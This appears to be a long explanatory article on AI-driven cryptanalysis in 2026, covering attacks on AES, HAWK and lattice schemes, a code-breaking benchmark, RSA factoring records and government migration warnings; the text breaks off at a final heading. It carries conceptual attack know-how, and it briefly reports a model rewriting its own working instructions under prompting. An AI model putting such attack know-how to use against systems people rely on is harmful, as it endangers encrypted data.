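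Anthropic also reported early results on two other ciphers. LEA, a cipher for small devices, has 24 rounds. The best previous attack on 13 of them needed 2⁹⁸ pairs of messages, but Mythos found one that needs fewer than 2³⁰ messages and runs in under an hour on a desktop computer. Mythos also found a practical attack on six of Serpent's 32 rounds, which published attacks had needed more than 2⁷⁰ pairs to break. Both improvements are larger than the one on AES, but neither attack comes close to breaking the full cipher.

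### A week to find, a month to check

Mythos at first dismissed AES as a target, replying that there was "nothing easy to find" in the world's most-studied block cipher. After a researcher told it that models give up too soon and need a lot of prompting, it rewrote its own working instructions to look for new ideas. Over the next three days it received only three more substantive messages, all telling it to keep pursuing ambitious results. *An improved attack on 7-round AES*, a blog post from July, notes that the model didn't independently decide to study AES or to publish anything.

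The idea and the refinements took about a week. Two researchers then spent nearly a month, and several hundred hours, becoming confident that the attack was correct. They weren't experts in cryptography, so specialists might have been quicker, but specialists would also have faced the problem that no computer can run the attack.

They tested the attack in parts instead. They ran the complete attack on a miniature AES with 24-bit keys and recovered all eight keys they tried. For seven rounds of the real cipher, they let the program use the key to skip the impossible parts, such as collecting 2¹⁰⁵ messages, and found that the remaining steps led back to the key for all 50 keys. They also used the proof checker Lean to prove that wrong guesses will rarely match the table. But the proof assumes that wrong guesses produce random data, and it covers full fingerprints, whereas the attack stores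 shortened ones, so they had to rely on measurements for the attack itself.

Green says checking results is the new bottleneck. He writes that models can produce real results, but "they're much better at producing results that look real but are misleading". A proof checker helps only if somebody has stated the right theorem, and it often takes an expert to judge whether the theorem is right.

AI can also do some of the checking. In June 2026, *Cryptanalysis of HAWK* (Nelson, Limbrey and colleagues, 2026) described an attack on HAWK that would have been far more damaging than Anthropic's, because the computation it required would have grown only moderately with the size of the key. The attack relied on four unproved assumptions. The cryptographer Markku-Juhani Saarinen took two days and perhaps a few hundred prompts to get AI models to implement it. Saarinen (2026) reports in *On AI & Cryptanalysis*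 that 17 of 2,467 trials succeeded on a toy version, but none of 51 succeeded when he doubled the size. He traced the failure to the fourth assumption.

Cong Ling, who co-wrote the failed attack, wrote to NIST's forum the day after HAWK's withdrawal that "AI has beaten humans at cryptanalysis". His group had also published a method in the spring that might have led to a result like Anthropic's. He felt that AI had outpaced them twice, in finding an attack and in finding their mistake.

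Slow checking offers little protection against the most dangerous attacks, because a thief can tell that a program works as soon as it recovers a private key. It mostly slows people who want to publish reliable results and people who must decide whether an alarming claim is true.

### A benchmark for code-breaking

Fluri and colleagues, a group of academics and Anthropic researchers, built CryptanalysisBench to track these abilities. It contains 191 algorithms, nearly all from past NIST competitions. As recently as May 2025, *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Cryptanalysis and Side-Channel Vulnerabilities* tested models largely on classical ciphers such as the Caesar cipher, which shifts each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet.

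In the new benchmark, an AI agent gets an algorithm's source code and normally two hours to write a program that attacks it. A separate computer holds the secret keys and answers only the queries a real attacker could make. The testers then run the program against fresh keys, so the agent can't score by describing a plausible attack. Some tasks only require telling two possible messages apart, and a guess would be right half the time. To pass those tasks, the program has to succeed in at least 17 of 20 trials, which would happen by guessing about once in a thousand attempts.

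The benchmark has 49 algorithms with known practical attacks. For nearly all of the other 142, the team found no published practical attack, so they also made weakened versions of them, for instance with shorter keys or fewer rounds.

| Model | Broken, of 49 with known practical attacks | Broken in at least one version, of the other 142 |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | 32 | 24 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 36 | 37 |
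| Claude Sonnet 5 | 37 | 29 |
| GPT-5.5 | 37 | 31 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 42 | 61 |

The middle column is the weaker evidence, because the models may remember published attacks from their training and because about a fifth of those successes exploited mistakes in the sample code rather than flaws in the design. The last column consists mostly of weakened versions of the algorithms. The models broke 14 of the 142 algorithms at full strength, but only two of those attacks exposed a real design flaw.

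One of the two was SpoC, an unsuccessful candidate in NIST's competition for ciphers suited to small devices. When both the message and its accompanying data are empty, SpoC skips a scrambling step it normally performs at the start. Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5 independently found that an attacker could combine one such empty message with a short ordinary one and recover the whole 128-bit key. Fluri and colleagues know of no earlier report of this simple attack, which people had apparently missed for years.

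A test on AIMer, a Korean signature scheme, showed the models' limits. The best attack on AIMer appeared in May 2026, after the models' training data ended, and can recover a secret from 11 related samples. None of the models rediscovered this attack. The most successful ones found a simpler method that needs about 24 samples and uses a trick that wasn't in the published paper.

Scores have risen quickly from one Claude model to the next. Of the 49 algorithms with known attacks, Haiku 4.5 broke none, Sonnet 4.5 broke 9, Opus 4.6 broke 30 and Mythos 5 broke 42. With 16 hours per task instead of two, Mythos 5 broke 47. It mostly used the extra time to finish attacks it had already identified, so programming seems to have limited it more than cryptography did. Fluri and colleagues couldn't score GPT-5.6 or Claude Fable 5 because those models' safeguards blocked the tests. These safeguards may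 stop some attackers, but they also make it harder for outsiders to assess the newest models.

### Two factoring records in 16 days

In September 2026 AI twice helped to break the record for factoring RSA challenge numbers, without finding any new mathematics. The old record, 829 bits, had stood since February 2020. PrimePages' *50286...78379 (130-digits)* (2026) gives one of the two prime factors of RSA-260, an 862-bit number that Eric Lu factored on 3 September. Sixteen days later Stephen Weis, who co-wrote the HAWK paper, factored an 896-bit number. According to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026), Lu used Devin, a coding agent from his employer Cognition, and Weis used Claude. The agents adapted existing open-source programs to run on graphics chips (GPUs) and ran them on otherwise idle machines.

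The best known method for numbers this large, the number field sieve, looks for two squares that differ by a multiple of the target. Take 3,233 again. The square of 57 is 3,249, which is 16 more than 3,233, and 16 is the square of 4. So

3,233 = 57² − 4² = (57 − 4) × (57 + 4) = 53 × 61

Nobody can find such a pair directly for a number hundreds of digits long, so the program collects an enormous number of smaller relations and combines some of them to make the two squares. Many computers can collect relations separately, and one can drop out without ruining the calculation, so idle GPUs suit this step well.

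An 896-bit number takes about seven times as much work as an 829-bit one, according to the standard formula for the method's running time. That is a modest step after six and a half years of hardware improvements. The old record probably lasted so long partly because few people wanted to spend months on the programming, which coding agents made much less tedious.

By the same formula, factoring a 1,024-bit number takes about 30 times as much work as factoring an 896-bit one. Weis said that many organisations with data-centre GPU fleets could now break 1,024-bit keys. US government rules stopped allowing such keys for new signatures after 2013, but some old equipment and email systems still use them, and their owners should treat them as breakable. Breaking a 2,048-bit key would take about 35 billion times as much work as the 896-bit record. The formula is approximate, but better software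 and spare GPUs can't make up a difference that large, so an attacker would need a better factoring algorithm or a code-breaking quantum computer.

### Good review or cheap attacks

Many people in the security industry took the withdrawal of HAWK as good news. Wetmore (2026), in *Claude Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK*, argued that NIST's evaluation had worked as it should, and CyberScoop's *Here’s what Anthropic found when it turned Mythos loose on encryption algorithms* quotes an executive at Keyfactor, another security company, who said much the same. Wetmore's company and Keyfactor both sell products for the move to post-quantum cryptography, so they benefit when people trust the process, but the record mostly supports them. Liu (2025), writing for NIST in *reminder about "Additional Digital Signatures for Post-Quantum Cryptography," round 2*, had encouraged cryptographers to attack the candidates.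 When HAWK advanced in May, NIST warned about its "relatively novel security assumptions", a phrase that a reader quotes in *Announcement of the 3rd Round Onramp Candidates* (2026). NIST (2026) expected the third round to last about two years, and the flaw became public after two and a half months.

The other interpretation is that attack research has become cheap. Pulles, one of HAWK's designers, had helped to show how an extra symmetry would weaken it. He and his colleagues knew most of what the attack required, and other researchers could have learned what to look for from the conference talk. No one else is known to have found the symmetry before Anthropic told the designers about it in June, eight or nine months after that talk. A supervisor without specialist training had used a model to find it in 60 hours, at a cost of about what a specialist might earn in a year.

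A research institute in Abu Dhabi had offered prizes for breaking small versions of McEliece, an old encryption system that resists all known quantum attacks. The highest-numbered challenge anyone solved before the contest closed in May 2024 was number 83. Saarinen used a method that came out of AI experiments to recover the keys for numbers 240, 246 and 252 in three to six minutes each on a laptop. He solved two other challenges on a server, and he estimates that all five would have earned him $50,000 two years earlier. The challenge numbers overstate the difficulty because they measure only a crude search. The method works only against certain weak settings and doesn't break the version of McEliece that people are meant to use.

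Both readings seem right, but they apply to different systems. Public review works well for a candidate like HAWK because nobody depends on it and its designers can withdraw it quickly. Anthropic points out that many ciphers in use have had less scrutiny than they deserve. Their owners would need months or years to replace them, and an attacker who found a flaw would have no reason to report it.

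Green expects symmetric ciphers such as AES to hold up better than public-key systems, because designers make symmetric ciphers messy on purpose, while public-key systems depend on a few tidy mathematical structures that too few people have studied. The July results fit that view, since the larger version of HAWK lost more than a third of its bits of security and the full AES lost none. He also thinks the timing is fortunate, because the world is replacing its public-key systems anyway and can still change its choices. Anthropic raised the harder case of a model breaking a system that people already rely on, and said that academia, industry and government would have to work out together what researchers should do.

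## The published attack on lattice cryptography, November 2026

Unlike HAWK, ML-KEM is already widely used. About 70 per cent of the browser traffic that reaches Cloudflare, a large web-infrastructure company, relies on it, usually alongside an older algorithm. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published a new quantum attack on the kind of lattice problem that ML-KEM and its companion signature standard, ML-DSA, are based on.

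An internal research version of Claude found the attack. It also found the results in three other papers released the same day, which support the security of lattice systems (Martin, 2026, *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*). Nobody can use the attack. It needs a large quantum computer, and at the key sizes in use it would be far slower than known attacks. The attack still worries cryptographers because it exploits a feature that ML-KEM and ML-DSA share.

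### Lattices with a repeating pattern

ML-KEM and ML-DSA rely on a problem called learning with errors. Someone chooses a list of secret numbers and publishes many equations that the secrets almost satisfy. Suppose the secrets are 2 and 3, and numbers wrap around at 17. Five times the first secret plus seven times the second is 31, which wraps to 14, but the published answer is 15. Anyone could find the secrets with school algebra if the published answers were exact, but each step of the algebra also multiplies the errors, and after a few steps they are large enough to hide the answer. This is a lattice problem because the possible sets of exact answers form a lattice, and the published set is close to one of its points.

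In an unstructured lattice, the multipliers in the equations (5 and 7 in the example) are all random. A system with 512 secret numbers and 512 equations needs 262,144 multipliers. In a structured lattice, a fixed rule generates most of the multipliers from a few. The rule in the US standards makes each new row by shifting the previous one a place to the right and moving its last number to the front with the sign reversed. The row (4, 3, −2, 1) gives (−1, 4, 3, −2), then (2, −1, 4, 3), then (−3, 2, −1, 4). One row of four numbers therefore determines a block of 16.

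The smallest version of ML-KEM uses four blocks arranged two by two, each 256 numbers wide, so 1,024 numbers describe the whole table. Mathematicians call the width of a block the degree, *n*, and the number of blocks along each side the rank, *k*. Lattices built this way are called module lattices. This structure shrinks keys considerably, so a public key for the smallest ML-KEM takes 800 bytes, while one for FrodoKEM, an unstructured alternative, takes about 9,600.

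Ryan (2026), the researcher who forged a proof for Google's quantum circuits in April, explains in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that the best practical attacks had ignored this repeating pattern and treated structured lattices as if they were as hard as unstructured ones. Claude's algorithm exploits the pattern, and for extremely large degrees it makes the structured problem easier than an unstructured one of similar size.

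Some people had expected trouble of this kind. In *Now It Can Be Told*, Aaronson (2026) recalls asking "why dance on the ledge?" when NIST settled on structured lattices in 2022. He would have accepted longer keys in return for a problem less likely to have a clever solution, and he never got an answer that fully made sense to him. Engineers argued that shorter keys save a lot of traffic because almost every secure connection has to send one. That's a good reason to use structured lattices, but it doesn't justify having no alternative ready.

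### Quasi-polynomial time

Computer scientists classify algorithms by how fast the work grows with the size of the problem, *n*. Work that grows as *n*³ is polynomial, and doubling *n* multiplies it by eight. An attack that takes only polynomial work usually rules out a cryptographic system. Designers want attackers to face exponential growth, such as 2ⁿ, where doubling *n* squares the work.

Quasi-polynomial growth is between polynomial and exponential growth, and much closer to polynomial. The standard example is *n* raised to the power log *n*. With logarithms to base 2, the work at *n* = 1,024 is 1,024¹⁰, or 2¹⁰⁰. At *n* = 2,048 it is 2¹²¹, about two million times as much. For an exponential attack that takes 2ⁿ steps, the work would increase from 2¹⁰²⁴ to 2²⁰⁴⁸.

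Before Anthropic released the papers, some members of a new panel of outside cryptographers, the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), examined the attack. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), its running time is roughly

*n*^(*p*(*k*) × log *n*)

where *p*(*k*) is a polynomial in the rank. If the rank stays fixed while the degree grows, this is quasi-polynomial. But the work also grows exponentially with *p*(*k*). In an update quoted by Tsai (2026), in *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms*, Aaronson called this the most important new information in the paper.

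### Faster in theory, slower in practice

With some help from AI models, CIRG also estimated how many quantum operations it would take to attack the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Even on assumptions that favour the attacker, the attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰. That number has 302 digits, whereas the number of atoms in the observable universe has about 80. CIRG called the algorithm "galactic", a computer science term for one that beats others only on problems too large to be of practical interest.

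A toy calculation shows how an attack can be much better in theory but useless in practice. Suppose *p*(2) is 20, a figure invented to fit CIRG's estimate. For comparison, take 2^(0.53*n*) as a rough formula for the older quantum attacks at rank 2.

| Degree *n*, at rank 2 | Older attacks (operations) | New attack (operations) |
|---|---|---|
| 256, as in the smallest ML-KEM | 2¹³⁶ | 2¹²⁸⁰ |
| 1,024 | 2⁵⁴³ | 2²⁰⁰⁰ |
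| 4,096 | 2²¹⁷¹ | 2²⁸⁸⁰ |
| 16,384 | 2⁸⁶⁸⁴ | 2³⁹²⁰ |

On these figures the new attack is the better one only above a degree of about 6,000, where both are hopeless.

ML-KEM and ML-DSA don't get near that size, because they reach higher security levels by adding blocks and keep the degree at 256. The largest ML-KEM has a rank of 4. If *p*(*k*) were 5*k*² (also invented, but equal to 20 at rank 2), going from rank 2 to rank 4 would raise the work needed for the new attack from 2¹²⁸⁰ to 2⁵¹²⁰, and for the older ones only from 2¹³⁶ to 2²⁷¹. So the designers happened to scale their systems in the way that this attack handles worst. FN-DSA, a related signature system that Ryan also lists as potentially affected, raises the degree from 512 to 1,024 for its higher security level. Raising the degree makes the new attack more competitive with the older ones, but both degrees are still far too small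 for it.

How reassuring these numbers are depends on what sort of improvement comes next. Before the paper came out, Aaronson warned that the constants in such algorithms "can be and very often are improved". A better constant would not be enough here, because making the attack a million times faster would lower the exponent only from 1,280 to 1,260. But if someone cut *p*(2) from 20 to 2, the work required would fall to 2¹²⁸, slightly less than for the older attacks in the table. Aaronson accordingly wrote in his update that the effect on real encryption might depend strongly on whether anyone can improve the dependence on rank. CIRG thinks it reasonable to expect a better attack in the near future, but leaves open whether it would take less work than the existing ones at the sizes people use.

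### Evidence on the other side

CIRG found that the supporting results strengthen the theoretical foundation of cryptography based on unstructured lattices. Such support is usually a reduction, a proof that anyone who could break a system could also solve an older, better-studied lattice problem. A reduction can't prove that the older problem is hard, but it means cryptographers have to worry about only that problem instead of two.

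Claude also tried and failed to find other attacks. Anthropic reported no better method for ordinary computers against any mainstream lattice system, and no better quantum method against unstructured ones. CIRG regards this as meaningful evidence that unstructured systems will resist quantum computers. Failed attacks are the same kind of evidence that supports every hardness assumption, and these came from a new and capable attacker. The strength of this evidence depends on how hard Claude tried, and CIRG asked AI companies to publish what they attempted, which systems they failed to break and how much effort they spent on each.

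Structured lattices have fared worse this year. Besides the attack on HAWK and the new quantum algorithm, CIRG mentions recent attacks that run on ordinary computers in slightly less than exponential time. Those attacks use OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing belief that certain logic puzzles always take exponential time to solve. None of this work breaks ML-KEM or ML-DSA, but three separate lines of attack on structured lattices within months are a reason to want a second option.

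Anthropic drew a similar conclusion. It still ranks both standards among the strongest public-key algorithms available but has less long-term confidence in structured lattices, according to Newsroom America's *Anthropic Reports Advance in Lattice Cryptography, Says Current Security Systems Unaffected* (2026). NIST has already chosen HQC, which uses different mathematics, as a backup for ML-KEM.

### What the proof checker settled

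Specialists would normally have argued for months about whether a claim like Anthropic's was true. That August, Simon (2026), a researcher at Amazon Web Services, had made an even larger claim. *A Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for the Dihedral Coset Problem* described a quantum method that, if correct, would solve lattice problems, including unstructured ones, in polynomial time. Gupte, Ragavan and Zhandry responded with a theorem that appears to rule out the approach. Simon revised the paper in October, but the three did not withdraw their theorem, and the dispute continued.

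Anthropic released its proofs in Lean, the proof checker its researchers had used for part of the AES attack. This makes a hidden mistake in the reasoning much less likely, so CIRG could spend its time on what the result means for real systems.

Lean checks a proof against the theorem as formally stated, but that statement may differ from the one in the paper. Martin reports that only AI models had compared Anthropic's formal statements with its papers by 1 December. Number 10's *AI Math Breakthroughs and the Reality of Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026) points to a list of differences between them that Anthropic published with the proofs. The Lean proofs also do not cover the "galactic" computing resources the attack would need, which people and AI models estimated.

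### Two weeks of rumours

Anthropic sent drafts to independent cryptographers and the US government on 16 November, according to *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026). Rumours began at about the same time and grew for two weeks. On 26 November, *Nature* ran a speculative story about a devastating breakthrough, and *The Guardian* followed two days later.

The most alarming version of the rumor was that somebody had broken RSA. Anthropic's papers have nothing to do with factoring, so this was false as a description of them. Nadim Kobeissi, a cryptographer who had seen a "very significant" result, said publicly that it did not concern RSA. Otto (2026) reported in *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries* that Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, had told customers that nothing public confirmed the talk of a fast factoring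 method.

Charles Hoskinson, a cryptocurrency executive who had heard about the work, posted a cryptographic hash of the main paper's title. Like the fingerprint Google published of its secret circuit, the hash would let Hoskinson prove later what he had known without revealing the title beforehand. But anyone can hash a guessed title and check whether the hashes match. Michael DeBono had Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Fable produce plausible titles until one matched. Adding a long random string to the title before hashing it would have prevented this.

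When only the title was public, Aaronson wrote that some of the main forms of post-quantum cryptography were "not really 'post-quantum' at all". He also said that the attack was probably impractical and posed no imminent danger. His update emphasizing rank, written after he could read the paper, was less alarming than his first conclusion.

People disagreed about who was to blame. Aaronson had told his blog readers that he was almost certain a real result existed, and many accused him of spreading rumours. He replied that he had only refused to lie when they asked him directly. He also couldn't see why Anthropic had not released the paper as soon as the rumours started, since nobody could use the attack. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When*, wished everyone had waited quietly for the disclosure, and noted the irony that announcing a group meant to give calm advice had fuelled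 the speculation.

The announcement of the group probably made the rumours worse, though it can't have started them, because the *Nature* story came first. Stephen Weis, the Anthropic researcher who had factored the 896-bit number in September, posted a link to a new website that listed 21 eminent cryptographers and promised a "forthcoming" statement. Weis then had to explain that the group was independent and that his post was not a hint.

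Sharing the drafts is the likelier cause. Hoskinson and Aaronson both knew something, though neither belongs to the group. During the argument over the bird flu papers, Ron Fouchier said that about ten people at most could keep a secret, and Anthropic's drafts, or news of them, evidently reached many more. By contrast, Anthropic told HAWK's designers in June about the attack on their scheme, and no comparable uproar preceded its publication in July.

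Some of the rumours may also have had another source. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that both had found separate, unpublished weaknesses in cryptography now in use, and said these were unrelated to the lattice papers. People who heard parts of both stories could easily have combined them.

### The panel and its advice

CIRG says it reviews advances in code-breaking and advises on how to disclose a break, tell the people affected and plan for resilience. Fourteen of its 21 members list a US university, and the others work in Europe, Singapore or industry. The members include Dan Boneh of Stanford, Nadia Heninger of UC San Diego and Matthew Green, who had judged the HAWK and AES attacks in the summer. All serve in a personal capacity. CIRG says "several" of them received the drafts on 16 November, two weeks before publication.

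CIRG released its assessment with the papers on 30 November. It found no break of either standard and recommended continuing the move to post-quantum cryptography, because a quantum computer could break the older systems with far fewer resources than the new attack requires. Google's design for attacking a 256-bit elliptic curve needs about 90 million Toffoli gates, or roughly 2²⁶, while the lattice attack needs more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations. Delaying ML-KEM because of the new attack would therefore leave an organisation using the more vulnerable system.

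Most of the group's other advice was precautionary. It advised those adopting the standards to choose the highest security level each application can support, which for ML-KEM and ML-DSA means a higher rank. It also advised them to combine two systems based on different mathematics, so that an attacker has to break both, and to design software in which an algorithm can be replaced quickly. CIRG urged NIST to standardise more kinds of public-key cryptography, even less efficient ones.

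Ryan advised people who already use ML-KEM to do nothing for now, arguing that a hurried change of keys or settings is more likely to expose data than the attack is. This is compatible with CIRG's advice, since it is much easier to pick a larger key for a new system than to replace one in a running system.

On 3 December NIST (2026) said it had assessed Anthropic's results and remained confident in its post-quantum standards. It told organisations to speed up their migration "aggressively", starting with high-risk and critical systems, and called on cryptographers to revisit their projections given what AI can now do. Ryan had expected sorting out the consequences to take weeks or months. NIST may have had a head start if the drafts sent to the government reached it. But three days is little time to judge how far others can improve the attack, which is the main uncertainty, so NIST's confidence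 is best read as a judgement about the attack as published.

### Outside review as a model

Because Lean checked the proofs, CIRG's members needed only two weeks to estimate the resources needed to run the attack. Two non-specialists had taken nearly a month to check the AES attack. The main benefit of the delay was that reporters had the estimate on the day they first saw the papers. The delay didn't protect anyone's data, because no one could have run the attack.

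The panel also seems to have reached its own conclusions rather than promoting Anthropic's. Anthropic concluded that the method could not become a real-world threat, whereas CIRG expected improvements and left the question open. The panel also pressed for alternatives to structured lattices and asked AI companies for information they had not volunteered.

Its members have other interests in the matter. Vadim Lyubashevsky of IBM helped design ML-KEM and ML-DSA. He and Chris Peikert of the University of Michigan, with Oded Regev, introduced the structured version of learning with errors in 2010. Few people are better qualified to assess an attack on it or have more of their life's work at stake. Publishing members' interests next to their affiliations would be more sensible than excluding experts like Lyubashevsky and Peikert, which would leave a panel that had to learn the subject first.

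The greater weakness is that the AI company controls what reviewers see. Anthropic decided which cryptographers got the drafts, what the drafts contained and when the results came out. Otto found that CIRG's website did not explain how the group chooses cases or publishes findings, or whether it has any formal authority. No company has to consult the group, and one with an embarrassing result could pick friendlier reviewers or none. Knodel praised CIRG and wanted more institutions like it, but a second volunteer panel would depend on the same companies for access.

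The lattice attack was also an easy test, because a leak could do little harm. The leaked title alone gave the type of lattice, the attack's approximate speed and the fact that it needed small rank. A rival could have learned considerably more from this title than from the wartime silence on fission, which suggested only that the subject was worth pursuing. If the attack had been practical, specialists with their own AI systems could have started looking for it before its targets had replaced their cryptography.

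## The undisclosed weaknesses and the faster move to new encryption, December 2026

Anthropic published its lattice attack in full, and the attack endangered nobody's data. Two days later, on 2 December 2026, US agencies warned of other weaknesses that AI companies had found in cryptography already in use. Nobody has published those findings, so outsiders have only a few short statements to work from.

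### Four days of statements

In a notice dated 2 December, NSA (2026) told the owners, operators and suppliers of national security systems, the networks that hold classified or military information, to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography immediately. The same day, the agency issued a joint statement with CISA, which helps protect civilian networks, and the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates cyber policy at the White House. Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle backed the call. Edoardo Persichetti, a cryptographer at Florida Atlantic University, told Paoletto that such a warning from the NSA was "quite rare".

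In its accompanying guidance, the NSA told operators to find and remove several encryption methods that aren't approved for national security systems. This list is weak evidence of what AI had broken, though some people read it as a clue. Matishak and Martin point out that the guidance doesn't describe the methods as weakened. The NSA would want them removed anyway because they aren't approved. For equipment that can't be upgraded yet, the NSA also suggested larger versions of established algorithms, such as RSA with 3,072-bit keys, as a stopgap.

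Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, wrote that day that his company had been briefed, that the matter was "a big deal" and that he couldn't give all the details yet (Ma, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027*). He then retreated to telling people to follow the NSA's guidelines (Shostack, 2026, *Pointers to cryptographic analysis*).

Britain confirmed the discovery on 3 December. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), told journalists that it was new and valid, affected algorithms in use, and was separate from the lattice papers. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that Whitehouse declined to name the algorithms or say whether the threat involved quantum computers. The NCSC had learned of the discovery from its American partner through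 classified channels. Whitehouse said that questions about who had made it, and why the details were secret, were "for NSA".

*OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) says the Financial Times reported that day that the findings came from OpenAI and Anthropic. That evening, NIST issued its own statement expressing confidence in the post-quantum standards. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, the privacy and security researcher Soghoian (2026) notes that this confidence seems to concern only the research Anthropic had published. NIST did not discuss the private findings.

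On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed the story in a joint statement. Their researchers had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models, had promptly told the US government, and had consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and "have always existed". The owners of affected systems will therefore have to replace the algorithm, and anything they have already encrypted with it has the same weakness.

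| Question | Public answer by 5 December |
|---|---|
| Who found the weaknesses? | Researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI, separately, with unreleased models |
| When? | "In recent months"; the exact dates are secret |
| What do they affect? | Some of the cryptography that protects the internet; the algorithms are secret |
| Do they affect the US post-quantum standards? | No |
| How do the attacks work? | Secret |
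| What would an attack cost? | Secret |
| Would an attacker need a quantum computer? | Secret |

Even the number of weaknesses is unclear. The companies used the plural, Whitehouse spoke of "a discovery", and the joint statement doesn't specify whether both companies found the same thing. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, adds that nobody has said whether the findings break the affected systems or only weaken some of the assumptions behind them. Ma correctly writes that AI, not quantum computers, discovered the flaws, but how a flaw was found doesn't show what an attacker would need to exploit it. For example, Claude used ordinary computers to find the lattice attack, but carrying out the attack requires a quantum computer.

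### Two descriptions of the same threat

In its own notice, the NSA said that the discoveries, together with existing concerns about quantum computing, present "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. In the joint statement, released the same day, the NSA and its two partners said that recent AI advances do not present "an immediate and widespread threat" to the affected cryptography.

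The notice and the joint statement can both be true. The notice covers the combined threat from quantum computers and AI, while the joint statement assesses the AI advances alone. Their readers also face different threats, since people who run classified networks have to worry about well-funded foreign intelligence services, and most businesses mainly worry about criminals. The joint statement denies only a danger that is both immediate and widespread, which leaves room for a danger to a few valuable targets today or to everybody in three years.

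British officials were more reassuring than the companies, which said only that there was no immediate threat "to the public", a phrase that leaves out governments. Whitehouse said there was "no immediate threat", without limiting this to the public. He didn't expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery, which he said would remain "the domain of national security", and he said people generally shouldn't worry about their bank accounts. The Prime Minister's office considered the risk serious but neither imminent nor pervasive, according to The News International's *Britain says AI advances pose encryption threat* (2026).

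These remarks suggest that the attack is, at least for now, too expensive or difficult for anyone but a government. But this is an inference from a few carefully worded sentences, written by people who had reasons to avoid causing panic or giving hints about the attack.

Rob Joyce, a former head of cybersecurity at the NSA, thought people were reading too much into the advisories, and called the move to new encryption a strategic priority rather than a tactical emergency. Experts quoted in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. They described the public evidence fairly, but the relevant evidence was secret.

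### Recording now and decrypting later

An eavesdropper can record an encrypted message and break it years later. Suppose a patient's browser connects to a hospital. Anyone who can tap the line can record the whole exchange, including the public-key step in which the two computers agree on a symmetric key. If an attack on that step becomes available ten years later, the eavesdropper can recover the symmetric key from the recording and read the patient's records, even if the symmetric cipher itself is sound. New encryption at the hospital won't protect the recorded exchange, because it applies only to new connections.

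The NSA and other US agencies warned in 2023 that this could be especially damaging for information that has to stay secret for a long time. The executive order of June 2026 said that foreign actors "may" already be collecting encrypted data for this purpose, according to a summary by the House Republican Policy Committee (2026). In December the NSA said that adversaries are doing so. It gave no examples, so the change in wording could reflect new intelligence or just less cautious drafting. Nobody can store all the world's traffic, so a collector would probably concentrate on embassies, defence suppliers and other targets whose secrets keep their value.

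### Mosca's inequality

Michele Mosca, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo in Canada, gave a simple test for whether an organisation is moving too slowly. Let *x* be the number of years its data must stay secret, *y* the number of years it needs to finish its migration, and *z* the number of years until somebody can break the old encryption. Some of its data is exposed if

*x* + *y* > *z*

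This is because the organisation will keep using the old encryption until year *y*. Whatever it sends on the last day must stay secret for another *x* years, until year *x* + *y*. If the attack arrives before then, someone who recorded that last message could use the attack to read it too soon.

Suppose an organisation's data must stay secret for 10 years, its migration will take 5 years, and an attack is 12 years away. The secrecy period and the migration add up to 15 years, which is more than 12, so the organisation has a problem even though it will finish migrating seven years before anyone can attack. Now suppose a new discovery brings the attack forward to year 6.

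| When the data is sent | Must stay secret until | If the attack comes in year 12 | If the attack comes in year 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years ago | Year 6 | Safe | Just safe |
| 2 years ago | Year 8 | Safe | Readable 2 years too early |
| Today | Year 10 | Safe | Readable 4 years too early |
| Year 2 | Year 12 | Just safe | Readable 6 years too early |
| Year 5, last day of the old system | Year 15 | Readable 3 years too early | Readable 9 years too early |

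If the attack comes in year 12, the exposed data is whatever the organisation sends between year 2 and year 5, and finishing the migration in two years instead of five would prevent any exposure. If the attack comes in year 6, nine years' worth of data is exposed, including four years' worth that the organisation has already sent. Even an immediate migration wouldn't protect that older data if someone recorded it. But each year cut from the migration would still protect a year's worth of new data, so migrating faster is worthwhile even if the attack comes early.

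Most estimates of *z* have been forecasts of when a code-breaking quantum computer will exist, ranging from 2027 to well after 2035. A mathematical discovery can reduce *z* without any change in hardware. The December findings may have reduced it a lot or hardly at all, and only the people with access to them can make an informed estimate.

### Why signatures are different

A recording of a signature contains no secret to decrypt. When a bank's website proves its identity to a browser in 2026, the browser checks the signature during that visit, and someone who learns to forge the signature in 2032 can't interfere with the earlier visit. For ordinary logins and website identity checks, *x* is therefore close to zero, and the test is whether *y* is greater than *z*. A five-year migration finishes in time whether the attack comes in year 12 or year 6. In the second case it has only one year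 to spare, and if the work runs two years late, attackers will have a year to forge signatures.

Long-lived equipment is an exception. Many devices check each software update against a public key fixed in their hardware. Suppose a power company installs a controller in year 4 and keeps it for 15 years, so that it trusts the old key until year 19. If attackers can forge signatures from year 6, they have 13 years to send it malicious updates that it will accept as genuine. So for signatures, *x* is how long equipment will go on trusting an old key, which can be longer than most secrets need to be kept.

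This is why the NSA's notice gives so much space to firmware, the basic software built into a device. Some firmware keys are difficult or impossible to change after purchase, so the agency wants buyers to write post-quantum requirements into their contracts now rather than risk having to replace the hardware later.

### The deadlines

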